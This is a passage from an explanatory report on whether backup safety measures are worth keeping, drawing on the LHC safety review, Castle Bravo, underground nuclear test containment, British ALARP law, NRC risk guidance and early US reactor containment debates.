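3. If they are both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

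The argument has defence in depth because each part serves as a backup if the one before it fails. Ord and colleagues consider the combination significantly stronger than any part alone.

*The Black Hole Case* objects that the 2008 review claimed to build on the 2003 study but largely gave up that study's main argument. It adds that the review's phrase "no conceivable danger" goes further than Giddings and Mangano did. An assessment it quotes describes the same change of argument as an improvement, because observations of stars had replaced theory that was only "highly plausible". The new argument was stronger, but the switch also suggests that the earlier assurance had weaker support than its readers might have thought.

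*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, at an Oxford conference, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. A figure that small is effectively zero in the formula, so the whole risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the probability of disaster would have to be if society accepted 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, a figure they chose only for illustration. Destroying the Earth would have killed its entire population, then 6.5 billion, so the probability would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought a figure that low needed its own supporting argument.

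A defender of the LHC could answer that a flaw in the review would not make disaster likely, because the collisions would still have to produce black holes that were stable, uncharged and fast-growing. Much of the dispute is about how small that makes P(X|not A). CERN ran the collider and no disaster followed, but Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies to that evidence too.

### Castle Bravo: the bomb that was two and a half times too powerful

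On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT), more than its designers had predicted. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives their best guess as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the prediction at 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts it at 6 to 7.

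About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and the designers did not expect the rest, lithium-7, to add much to the explosion. But neutrons turned the lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It* explains. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the theory but left out a reaction. The Trinity forecast had been even further off, but Bravo's designers had nine more years of experience.

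The decision to leave nearby islanders at home depended on the wind. Planners marked out a wedge where harmful fallout might land, 30 degrees wide and reaching 500 miles from the bomb. They set its direction from the high-altitude winds and did not allow it to include inhabited islands. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, explains that this wedge was separate from the better-known Danger Area, a closed military zone around the test site.

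The first proposed boundary of the Danger Area would have cut the people of Rongelap, an atoll east of Bikini, off from Ailingnae, where they fished and gathered breadfruit. Strict enforcement might have meant removing them. The navy decided they were no threat to security and moved the boundary so that both atolls lay outside it, which let the islanders keep their homes and fishing grounds. But the zone was meant to keep out spies and attackers, so being outside it did not mean the islanders would be safe from fallout.

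Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. The task force evacuated Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik, but people on Utirik were still waiting to leave two days after the test. About 665 island residents received excessive doses of radiation. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat and gave 23 of its crew radiation sickness.

Kunkle and Ristvet dispute that the yield came as a complete surprise. The test staff had asked the designers to calculate an upper limit, which the designers sent by radiotelegram on 18 February. It was a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations", and Kunkle and Ristvet say it was as high as 15 megatons. The task force's policy was to protect people against the largest possible yield and equipment against the most likely one. William Ogle, who led the scientific staff, had used his own limit of more than 15 megatons to set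 the distances for aircraft, which may have saved lives. The published range of 4 to 8 megatons is compatible with this account if it covers only the yields the designers thought likely.

The historians also argue that Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even at its predicted yield. A 7-megaton test later in the series made a cloud almost as large as Bravo's. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, so he was not neutral, but the sizes of the clouds were measured. The comparison doesn't show that the doses would have been as high, and the historians accept that the extra yield made matters worse.

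If they are right, a correct yield forecast would not have kept fallout off the islands. The weather forecast was also wrong, and the fallout went further east than expected. Bravo exploded on a reef, so its cloud carried heavy coral particles that soon fell. Evacuating the islanders before the test would have protected them whatever the yield or the wind.

### Baneberry and the panel that reviewed later tests

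American designers later moved their tests underground, where rock serves as the containment. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, describes how the explosion opens a cavity and pushes the surrounding rock outwards. The rock then springs back and locks around the cavity like the stones of an arch, closing cracks through which gas could escape. Workers also fill the shaft above the bomb with gravel, sand and solid plugs.

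In 1970 a test in Nevada called Baneberry broke through to the surface and released 6.7 million curies of radioactivity. Monitors tracked the material as far as the Canadian border, and the government suspended testing for seven months. Investigators first blamed an undetected layer of water that had turned to steam. Later analysts rejected this explanation and pointed to three features of the site: waterlogged clay too weak to form the arch, a buried cliff of hard rock that reflected the force of the explosion back, and a nearby fault that gave the gas a way out. In terms of the formula, the model of the ground had failed, and nearly 20 years later the exact cause was still uncertain.

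The government reorganised the review of tests and added members who knew more about rock and groundwater. The new Containment Evaluation Panel, which first met in March 1971, had a chairman and up to 11 members. Its guidelines told them to ignore cost, schedules and the aims of the test. They did not vote. Each member gave an independent judgement and put the test in a category:

- **A:** high confidence in successful containment
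- **B:** less, but still adequate, confidence
- **C:** some doubt
- **Unable to categorise**

The panel could not stop a test, but by 1989 officials had never requested permission to fire one that had received even one C. The panel had no rule for turning its categories into probabilities, so "adequate" confidence might have meant a one in 100 chance of failure or a one in a million chance. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that choosing between them requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

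The panel's record gives a better idea of what its ratings were worth. In more than 200 tests, it failed to predict four containment failures:

| Test | Panel's ratings | Release | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camphor, 1971 | Six in the top category | 360 curies, detected on site only | Gas leaked through a pipe that had not closed fully, then wore away the plug. |
| Diagonal Line, 1971 | All A except one B | 6,800 curies, detected off site | Carbon dioxide from the rock probably pushed radioactive gas to the surface. |
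| Riola, 1980 | Eight A | 3,100 curies, detected off site | The bomb gave a small fraction of its expected yield, and a plug failed. |
| Agrini, 1984 | Seven A, two B | 690 curies, detected on site only | Gas pushed material up through the collapsed rock. |

That is a failure rate of just under 2 per cent for tests in which most of the panel had high confidence. The largest of these releases was about a thousandth of Baneberry's, so containment had clearly improved. But A ratings from the panel could not justify claiming that the chance of a leak was one in a million.

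Riola shows that a smaller explosion isn't necessarily safer. Low-yield tests in shafts were generally more likely to leak, partly because a weak explosion is less likely to form the arch of compressed rock.

The panel could also be right about containment but miss another danger. At Midas Myth in 1984, a tunnel test that had received nine A's, all the radioactive material stayed inside the innermost containment vessel. Three hours later the ground above collapsed and injured several people, one of whom later died of complications. Tests of the same yield and depth elsewhere on the site had sometimes produced craters, but no tunnel test had, so nobody had analysed the possibility.

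Most tunnel tests had three containment vessels, one inside another, each designed to hold the explosion alone. For Misty Rain in 1985, planners left out the middle one because the tunnels were so large. Two of the closures failed to shut completely and some radioactive material leaked past them, though there was no uncontrolled release. A year later, at Mighty Oak, material escaped from the first two vessels and only the third held. The lack of an uncontrolled release at Misty Rain was therefore weak evidence that later tests could safely omit a vessel.

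Officials prepared for a leak at every test, whatever the panel had concluded. Before each one, the weather service predicted where fallout would land after a massive release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had monitors ready downwind and had plans to shelter or evacuate people, provide clean feed for livestock and replace contaminated milk. If the predicted dose was too high in places where the EPA could not take such steps, officials postponed the test. They also required at least three hours of daylight after the explosion to track any cloud. Weather delayed about a third of the tests, by up to 16 days.

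The fallout model had its own margin for error. It used measurements from Pike, a 1964 test that had leaked badly. If a release were ten times larger than assumed, the distance at which people would receive a given dose would only about double. The Office of Technology Assessment calls such precautions "a requirement not an extravagance", because predictions about the ground rely on samples and simplified models.

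### Checks to run on a forecast

**Planners need a second team to estimate the risk using a different model or different evidence.** Repeating the same calculation can catch arithmetic slips or confused units, but it would not have caught the error at Bravo if the second team had started from the same list of reactions. In the worked example, a second argument with its own one in 1,000 chance of being wrong would cut the chance that both are wrong to one in a million, if their errors were independent. If the risk when both are wrong is still one in 100, the total falls to about one in 100 million. But if both arguments share an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the total can't fall much below one in a million.

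**One test is to compare past forecasts with what happened.** The forecasters may have no record on the rare disaster itself, but Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A short record is weak evidence, since even 200 tests without a leak would show only that the chance of a leak in any one test was below about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

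Past successes may also have had a safety margin that the next experiment lacks. Planners of early nuclear tests in Nevada based their formula for how deep to bury a bomb on a single explosion in 1957. The next few tests went well, but those bombs were buried deeper than the formula required. In 1958 the planners buried a bomb called Blanca at exactly the calculated depth, and the explosion broke through to the surface. They then added a few hundred feet to the formula. Planners later based the depth on the largest yield a bomb could credibly produce, which could be well above the expected yield.

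**A single mistake can defeat both the forecast and the backup.** In the worked example, 99.99 per cent of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a backup that works only when the argument is right would remove at most 0.01 per cent of the risk. Planners can check for shared assumptions by listing those behind the forecast beside those behind the backup. At Bravo, a wind forecast would have appeared in both lists if the planners had used it to decide where to station rescue ships. Stationing ships at every inhabited atoll within range would have removed it from the backup's list.

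## Weigh what the measure prevents against what it costs

Once planners have a table of outcomes with a probability for each, they can estimate whether a contingency measure is worth keeping. For every outcome, they take the loss they would suffer without the measure, subtract the loss they would suffer with it, and multiply the difference by the outcome's probability. They add up the results and subtract what the measure will still cost:

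value of keeping = sum over outcomes of [probability × (loss without the measure − loss with it)] − remaining cost

Planners keep the measure if the losses it would prevent exceed its cost. Those losses can include injuries, damage, delay and spoilt data, so planners have to express them all in one unit, usually money.

### A worked example

Suppose a team is about to test an explosive device and could put a steel vessel around it. The figures here are invented, in arbitrary units. If the device fizzles, the vessel saves material worth 100. If it partially explodes, the vessel breaks into fragments that cause 10 units of extra damage. If it fully explodes, the vessel spoils measurements worth 5. Installing the vessel costs 2.

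The table works out the value of the vessel under a cautious forecast and a confident one.

| Outcome | Loss prevented | Cautious forecast | Contribution | Confident forecast | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 100 | 10% | +10 | 3% | +3 |
| Partial explosion | −10 | 15% | −1.5 | 7% | −0.7 |
| Full explosion | −5 | 75% | −3.75 | 90% | −4.5 |
| Installation | | | −2 | | −2 |
| **Value of keeping** | | | **+2.75** | | **−4.2** |

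The team should install the vessel under the cautious forecast and leave it out under the confident one. The decision changes almost entirely because the confident forecast gives a lower chance of a fizzle. The harm the vessel does barely changes, from 5.25 to 5.2.

That harm still decides whether the vessel is worth installing. If the team had counted only the saved material and the cost of installation, the vessel would have seemed worth 3 − 2 = +1 under the confident forecast, and they would have installed it. The difference between the losses can be negative, as it was for Jumbo in any successful test, though planners tend to assume that a safety measure is useless at worst.

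The figure of 100 is also right only if the vessel always works. If it held in only 70 per cent of fizzles and saved nothing in the others, it would prevent an average loss of 70 per fizzle. Its value under the cautious forecast would then be 7 − 5.25 − 2 = −0.25, and the team should leave the vessel out.

### Which costs and savings to count

Money already spent should not affect the decision. Suppose the vessel cost 50 to build. The team can't recover that money by installing it, so under the confident forecast they should leave it in the yard, even if that is embarrassing. Under the cautious forecast they should install it, because installation costs only 2 more and the benefit is 4.75. Building the vessel for this test alone would still have been a mistake, since the total cost is 52.

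Money the team could still recover does count as a cost. If a buyer would pay 4 for the unused vessel and nothing for a used one, the team gives up 4 by installing it. Under the cautious forecast, the value of installing it then falls from +2.75 to −1.25.

In its guidance to inspectors, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, allows employers to count the costs of installing, running and maintaining a measure, as well as any production they lose because of it. They can't argue that they are too poor to afford it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, warns against inflated costs in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide it reissued in October 2025. If a new safeguard lengthens a shutdown that the operator had already planned, the operator should count only the extra days.

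When planners estimate what backup containment would prevent, they should include the cost of dealing with an accident as well as the direct harm. UKOPA (2025), which represents British pipeline operators, counts avoiding evacuations, food bans and land restrictions as benefits of a safety measure.

A measure can also move a risk from one group of people to another. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) gives the example of fitting an existing crude oil pipeline with a shut-off valve on the seabed. The valve might make the platform safer for its crew, but divers would have to risk their lives to install it. A calculation that covered only the crew would leave out the risk to the divers.

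A measure's value depends on which other measures are in place. Suppose an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000. The team has two independent backups, each of which costs 2 and would prevent the loss nine times out of ten.

- With no backup, the expected loss is 10.
- With one backup, it is 1.
- With both, it is 0.1.

The second backup reduces the expected loss by only 0.9, so the team can save money by dropping either one. But if two managers each review one backup on the assumption that the other will stay, both will decide to drop theirs. Together they will save 4 and raise the expected loss by 9.9. Planners should therefore compare whole sets of measures, or redo the calculation each time they drop one.

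### The break-even probability

Planners often disagree about the exact chance of a bad outcome. They may not need to agree on a figure, because the decision depends only on whether the chance is above or below the break-even probability.

Let p be the probability of the bad outcome and B the loss the measure prevents if it happens. Let H be the average harm the measure does if the bad outcome doesn't happen, and C the remaining cost. The value of keeping the measure is then:

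pB − (1 − p)H − C

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p = (C + H) / (B + H)

If the measure does no harm, H is zero and the formula becomes C / B, the version used earlier for the test pit's lid.

For the steel vessel, B is 100 and C is 2. Under the cautious forecast, a full explosion is five times as likely as a partial one, so H is (10 + 5 × 5) / 6, or about 5.83. The break-even probability is 7.83 / 105.83, or about 7.4 per cent. Under the confident forecast, it is 7.0 per cent. Two engineers who put the chance of a fizzle at 10 and 20 per cent can therefore agree to install the vessel. If their estimates are 3 and 10 per cent, they have to find out whose estimate is closer to the truth.

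The break-even probability falls as the loss the measure prevents grows. The table changes only B and keeps the vessel's other figures from the cautious forecast.

| Loss prevented in a fizzle | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 14 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 130 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 130,000 |

The numerator stays at 7.83 while the denominator grows, so a loss ten times as large cuts the break-even probability to about a tenth. When the break-even probability is one in 130,000, even a very reassuring forecast may not be enough to justify dropping the measure. In the earlier example, allowing for the chance that the argument was flawed raised the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 100,000, which is above break-even and would justify keeping the vessel.

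Planners still can't justify every measure by imagining a large enough disaster, because B is only the loss that the measure would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total loss. If the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000,000 and the vessel would reduce that by 1 per cent, B is 10,000. If the disaster would destroy the vessel and do just as much harm, B is zero, and no probability of disaster would justify the vessel on those grounds. H can also be large. If a shutdown system could cause a serious accident by operating at the wrong moment, it has to prevent more harm than it causes.

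The formula treats one accident that kills ten people as equal to ten accidents that each kill one. HSE gives the single accident more weight because it believes society is more averse to it. A planner who agrees should use a larger B, which lowers the break-even probability further.

### The value of waiting

The comparison so far assumes that the team must decide immediately. If dropping the measure can't be undone and more evidence is coming, the team may do better to wait for that evidence.

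In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice about whether to develop wild land. Developed land is hard to restore if it turns out to have been more valuable wild than expected. They showed that the expected benefits of building therefore have to cover the loss of the option to keep the land wild, as well as the ordinary costs. The same year, the French economist Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible options too often. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

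Suppose the team with the steel vessel will test the device's components next week. The trial has a 90 per cent chance of going well, which would leave the confident forecast in place. If it goes badly, the chances will be 40 per cent for a fizzle, 20 per cent for a partial explosion and 40 per cent for a full one. Installing the vessel would then be worth 40 − 2 − 2 − 2 = +34. Keeping the vessel on standby until the trial costs 0.5, and the team can't remove it after installing it.

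| Choice today | If the trial goes well (90%) | If the trial goes badly (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | −4.2 | +34 | −0.38 |
| Keep on standby, and install only after a bad trial | −0.5 | +33.5 | +2.9 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team that averaged the two forecasts would put the chance of a fizzle at 6.7 per cent, just below the break-even probability. It would therefore abandon the vessel and give up an option worth 2.9, which is the mistake Henry described.

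A 10 per cent chance of gaining 34 makes standby worth up to 3.4, if the team can be sure of installing the vessel in time. If it had only a one in ten chance of doing so after a bad trial, standby would be worth 0.34, less than the 0.5 it costs, and the team should abandon the vessel.

Standby is also a waste of money if no evidence will arrive before the deadline, or if no possible result would change the decision. It is worth less if the team could cheaply postpone the test and repair the device after a bad trial. If installing a measure is the irreversible step, as with a concrete plug in a shaft, option value can be a reason to leave it out for now.

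### ALARP and gross disproportion

The keep-or-drop formula gives a pound spent on safety the same weight as a pound of harm, but British law gives more weight to the harm. It requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call a risk that meets this standard ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable").

The leading case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to prevent it. The owner could omit the measure only if the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE interprets this as a bias on the side of safety. An employer has to adopt a measure even if the sacrifice is somewhat greater than the harm it would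 prevent, but may refuse if the sacrifice is vastly greater.

HSE has no formula for when a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but it believes that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, he proposed that a measure could cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion was gross. For risks to the public, he proposed a factor of about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was higher. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, now-withdrawn HSE guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, used a similar range.

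If a measure does no harm of its own, planners can include the factor, F, by changing the break-even probability from C / B to C / (F × B). For the workshop lid, the break-even probability was one in 500. If the loss it would prevent were injuries to workers, a factor of three would lower that to one in 1,500. The engineers would then have to keep the lid at probabilities between one in 1,500 and one in 500, where the ordinary formula would let them drop it.

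HSE notes that the bias also partly compensates for imprecise estimates. Oil & Gas UK recommends checking whether realistic changes to the inputs would change the result. Where the consequences could be severe, it says the assessment should be cautious enough that uncertainty is unlikely to lead to a less safe choice. If people's lives depended on the vessel, a team that could only estimate the chance of a fizzle as between 3 and 10 per cent would have to take the upper end seriously.

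ONR also doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own, only as support for a reasoned argument. Planners can't use one to justify an intolerable risk. They can't use one to reject relevant good practice (the controls that normally make similar risks ALARP) unless their alternative is at least as good.

These rules fit experiments less well than routine work, because there may be no established practice for something nobody has done before. Where none exists, ONR treats the nearest good practice as a starting point for a more detailed case, and Oil & Gas UK expects a more precautionary approach. Planners of a new experiment therefore have to rely more on their own analysis, although they have less evidence to base it on.

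### Reverse ALARP

Reverse ALARP is the argument that an operator may remove an existing safeguard because the savings are larger than the added risk. It leaves out the ordinary ALARP test's bias towards safety, so it is not simply that test in reverse.

Suppose a safeguard costs £200,000 over its life and prevents £100,000 of expected harm to workers. If operators must install safeguards that cost up to three times the harm they prevent, the operator has to install this one. If reverse ALARP were a valid argument, the operator could remove it the next day because it costs more than the harm it prevents. An inspector could then order the operator to put it back.

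HSE avoids this by applying the same test in both directions. Employers may relax their controls when circumstances change, provided that the new controls still keep the risks ALARP. HSE won't accept a much cheaper option that gives less protection if the more protective one is reasonably practicable. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE took a stricter tone and expected relaxation to be "exceptional". Its two examples were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

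Oil & Gas UK uses the term for a narrower argument, about safeguards that no longer work. For example, a fire pump might fail on an oil platform with two years left to run. A new pump would cost £2 million and prevent £100,000 of expected harm in that time. The cost is 20 times the benefit, so the operator might claim that replacing the pump is grossly disproportionate. Oil & Gas UK rejects this, reasoning that the operator originally installed the pump, so having one must be good practice. In its view, the operator has to repair or replace the pump unless the original reason for it has changed, for example because the fire hazard has gone.

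This rule is stricter than the ordinary ALARP calculation, but without it, operators could neglect a safeguard in the last years of a platform's life, wait for it to fail, and then argue that a new one would cost too much for the time left. Experiment planners could use this argument even more, and against almost any safeguard, because an experiment may last only minutes.

ONR is more flexible about improvements to old nuclear sites. It may accept that an upgrade is not worthwhile if the site has a fixed closing date, typically no more than ten years away, and the risk is below ONR's upper limits. But this does not allow the operator to remove an existing safeguard.

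### Regulatory Guide 1.174

In the United States, the NRC takes a different approach. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 is for operators who want to change their plant's licensing terms and support the request with a risk calculation. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) announced the guide's third revision.

NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3* limits how much a change at a nuclear plant may add to two measures of risk, both expressed per reactor per year. Core damage frequency is how often engineers expect an accident to damage the reactor's fuel severely. Large early release frequency is how often they expect a large amount of radioactive material to escape before people nearby can evacuate.

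| NRC's position on the change | Added core damage frequency | Added large early release frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Will generally consider it | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Will consider it if the plant's total is low enough | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000, with a total below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, with a total below 1 in 100,000 |
| Will not normally consider it | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million |

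These limits are the same whether the operator would save a thousand dollars or a billion.

The second measure, large early release frequency, matters for backup containment because a containment building does little to prevent core damage. Suppose a reactor has a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 per year, and that every such accident would cause a large early release without a containment building, but only 5 per cent would with one. Removing the building would leave the core damage frequency unchanged but add 0.95 in 100,000 per year to the large early release frequency, more than nine times the upper limit.

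Now suppose a new design has a core damage frequency of one in 20 million. Removing its containment building could add at most one in 20 million to the frequency of releases from core damage, which is half the lowest threshold in the table. Based on these numbers alone, the NRC could consider the request.

Under the guide, the numbers alone are not enough. The change must also be consistent with defence in depth, which includes keeping several barriers around the radioactive material and a reasonable balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects. The operator must maintain adequate safety margins, comply with the other regulations unless it is asking for an exemption, and monitor the results of the change. A proposal to remove the whole building would have great difficulty meeting the defence-in-depth requirement. That requirement also protects against an argument failure,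 because the building would still be there if the one-in-20-million figure turned out to be wrong.

### The objection that useless measures stay for ever

Rules like these make it easier to add a safeguard than to remove one, so critics can object that useless measures will accumulate. Suppose a site spends £500,000 a year on a safeguard that prevents one death every thousand years, which comes to £500 million per death prevented. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the cost is 500 times the benefit. No regulator would require a new site to install the safeguard. If the old site has to keep it, the site can't spend that money on something that would save more lives, and maintaining the safeguard may put workers at risk.

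The regulators allow removal, but the operator has to make the case for it. HSE permits changes to controls when circumstances change, and ONR allows operators to depart from good practice if they can show that the risk is still ALARP. ONR also expects regular reviews of what counts as good practice, as knowledge and technology change. The NRC wrote its guide for operators who want to alter their plants, including by relaxing requirements.

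There are good reasons to make the operator justify removing a safeguard. Its cost appears in the accounts every year, but its benefit may not be visible until there is an accident. The person who proposes removing it may also not know why it is there.

This answer works well when the hazard has shrunk or new evidence shows it was never as serious as people thought. It is less convincing for a measure that was a poor idea from the start, because only the operator's opinion has changed. Oil & Gas UK's reasoning is especially open to criticism here. A company's decision to install a safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard is good practice, because the company might have been overcautious or trying it out. HSE itself warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice. A strict rule could also discourage companies from trying new safeguards if they expect to have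 to keep them.

The British government has tried to reduce the burden of showing that a risk is ALARP without changing the test. Its *Ways of Working Principles* for the nuclear industry call for a more flexible approach and for earlier discussions between companies and regulators. The government expects this to reduce costs and delays. *Nuclear industry*, the page that introduces the principles, states that the legal duties remain the same.

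Whether planners can justify dropping the vessel depends largely on why their forecast has improved. If new component trials lower the estimated chance of a fizzle from 10 per cent to 3, they have the kind of evidence covered by HSE's withdrawn guidance, which mentioned a substance that proved less toxic. They have a much weaker case if the same team reworked the same data and reached a lower figure as the deadline approached, because their circumstances have hardly changed.

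## When the predicted accident would defeat the containment

Planners sometimes find that an accident would break the backup as well. The backup prevents nothing in that accident, but it may still help in others. In 1966, American reactor regulators faced the prospect of a meltdown severe enough to break a containment building. They kept the buildings because they had to plan for other accidents too.

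### Why larger reactors put the building in doubt

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission products in its fuel continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, this decay heat can melt the core. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 study estimated that if the emergency cooling and the containment both failed after such a break, the harm would be 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage.

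For small reactors, experts thought the containment building would hold even if the core melted through the pressure vessel, the thick steel container around it. They worried more that someone might leave a door open. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, therefore treated the building as an independent last line of defence.

Power companies then began to order much larger reactors. The second unit at Indian Point, in New York State, would generate 916 megawatts, three times as much as the first. According to the NRC's history of reactor regulation in this period, this growth reduced the safety margin because larger cores produce more decay heat and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. A building's ability to withstand rising heat and pressure depends partly on its volume. If a reactor's power triples while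 the building's volume only doubles, each cubic metre has to absorb 50% more heat.

Molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor into the ground, which engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome". It might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release gases that would explode. Another worry was that zirconium, the metal around the fuel in most reactors, reacts with hot steam to give off hydrogen.

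The doubts came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, experts who reviewed each proposed plant but could not refuse a licence. In 1965 the committee asked what would happen if a pressure vessel burst. A General Electric representative suggested that the building could withstand a partial break but not a complete one. Manufacturers replied that a complete break would never happen. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built Jumbo and now made pressure vessels, put the possibility at zero. One industry representative asked where such questions would stop. The objection was fair, because a committee can always imagine a worse accident.

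The following summer the committee asked what a melted core would do at Indian Point and at a new reactor at Dresden, in rural Illinois. Neither the power companies nor the manufacturers had a satisfactory answer. One member had expected an easy review of the Dresden reactor because the AEC had already approved an identical one there.

### The Ergen task force

Westinghouse, the manufacturer for Indian Point, offered to install a water-cooled "core catcher" to stop and solidify molten fuel below the vessel, but did not consider it a proven safeguard. General Electric had no way to deal with a melted core and added another emergency cooling system to make melting less likely.

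The committee accepted both plants with improved cooling. It also drafted a letter urging the AEC to make the cooling more reliable and to develop reactors that could withstand a meltdown. The commissioners feared that the letter would alarm the public and asked the committee to hold it back while a task force studied the problem. William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned that this membership might make the report too optimistic.

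The task force's report, published in October 1967, was the first official public statement that a containment building might fail after a loss of coolant. If the largest pipe broke and the emergency cooling did not work, the core would probably melt and the molten fuel would get through the containment within a few hours to a few days.

The task force nevertheless advised the AEC to put its main effort into preventing a meltdown. It considered the existing cooling systems reliable enough to prevent one, though it wanted more research on them and stricter standards for pipes, pumps and valves. It recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a meltdown, at least until researchers knew more about how molten fuel behaves. This disappointed the advisory committee, which had asked for those designs.

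INSAG's argument for putting prevention first applied here. Engineers could roughly calculate how much water a core needed, but nobody could confidently predict what tons of molten fuel would do to a concrete floor.

Manufacturers asked whether better accident prevention meant they could now spend less on equipment that limited the effects of an accident. General Electric suggested "compensating adjustments" of this kind. Clifford Beck, a senior AEC regulator, advised the Commission against them, arguing that plants needed both kinds of safeguard until a major accident became so unlikely that the AEC could disregard it.

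Distance gave some further protection. While the questions about meltdowns remained open, the advisory committee was willing to approve large reactors at remote sites but not in cities. The AEC's regulators also opposed building in cities, but they disagreed with the committee about stricter equipment rules there. They insisted that any safety feature required in a city be required everywhere.

### Would the emergency cooling work?

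The AEC had come to rely on a cooling system that nobody had tested in a real loss-of-coolant accident, rather than on a building that might fail. It planned to run such tests in a small reactor in Idaho. In 1967 the final tests were scheduled for 1972. Design changes, poor management and tight budgets delayed them, and by early 1970 the AEC did not expect to begin the tests with nuclear fuel until late 1974. Meanwhile, it kept licensing plants, and federal budget officials asked why it needed more safety research if the plants were safe enough to license.

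By the summer of 1970, experiments in Idaho and elsewhere had suggested that after a loss of coolant, the core might get hotter and refill with water more slowly than engineers had predicted. Tests on a small-scale model in November and December gave more worrying results. Researchers heated an imitation core with electricity, let the water escape and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break as the original water.

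This result was weak evidence about a real reactor. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. It had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so its emergency coolant had fewer routes to the core. But the researchers had not predicted the result, and that failure cast doubt on the computer models engineers used to show that full-sized systems would work.

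Oak Ridge researchers then reported two problems with the metal tubes around the fuel. The tubes might swell by more than 100 per cent and block the flow of water, although industry tests had put the limit at 60 per cent. They could also become brittle and shatter below the 2,700°F that manufacturers claimed. The researchers found significant damage after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

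The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, but the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. The next month the AEC issued temporary rules without waiting for its review team to finish. The rules limited the tubes to 2,300°F. They also required manufacturers to assume that no emergency coolant would reach the core while the reactor was losing its water and pressure, and so to count a quarter to a third of the supply as lost. To comply, some plants would have to cut power, by 2 per cent at Indian Point and an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at Turkey Point in Florida.

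The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a campaign group, said that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences. The small-scale tests did not justify so strong a claim, but they did support the group's other complaint, that the AEC was building plants before it had established that they were safe. Some government scientists privately shared the group's doubts about the new rules. In December 1971 a licensing board declined to license Indian Point's second unit because the board did not have enough information.

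A public hearing on the rules began in January 1972 before a board of AEC employees. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), critics of the case for emergency cooling, the parties were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, 18 power companies and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups with UCS as its technical adviser. The Commission announced new requirements at the end of 1973. The NRC's history concludes that the technical problems could be solved with time, money and effort, and that the AEC did itself more harm by trying to reassure the public before it had evaluated the problems.

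The delay matters for other planners who respond to a weak backup by improving prevention. The AEC began to depend on emergency cooling in 1966 but did not learn until 1970 that its models could not predict the results of a simple test. During those years, it scheduled the research as though it were not urgent.

### Three Mile Island

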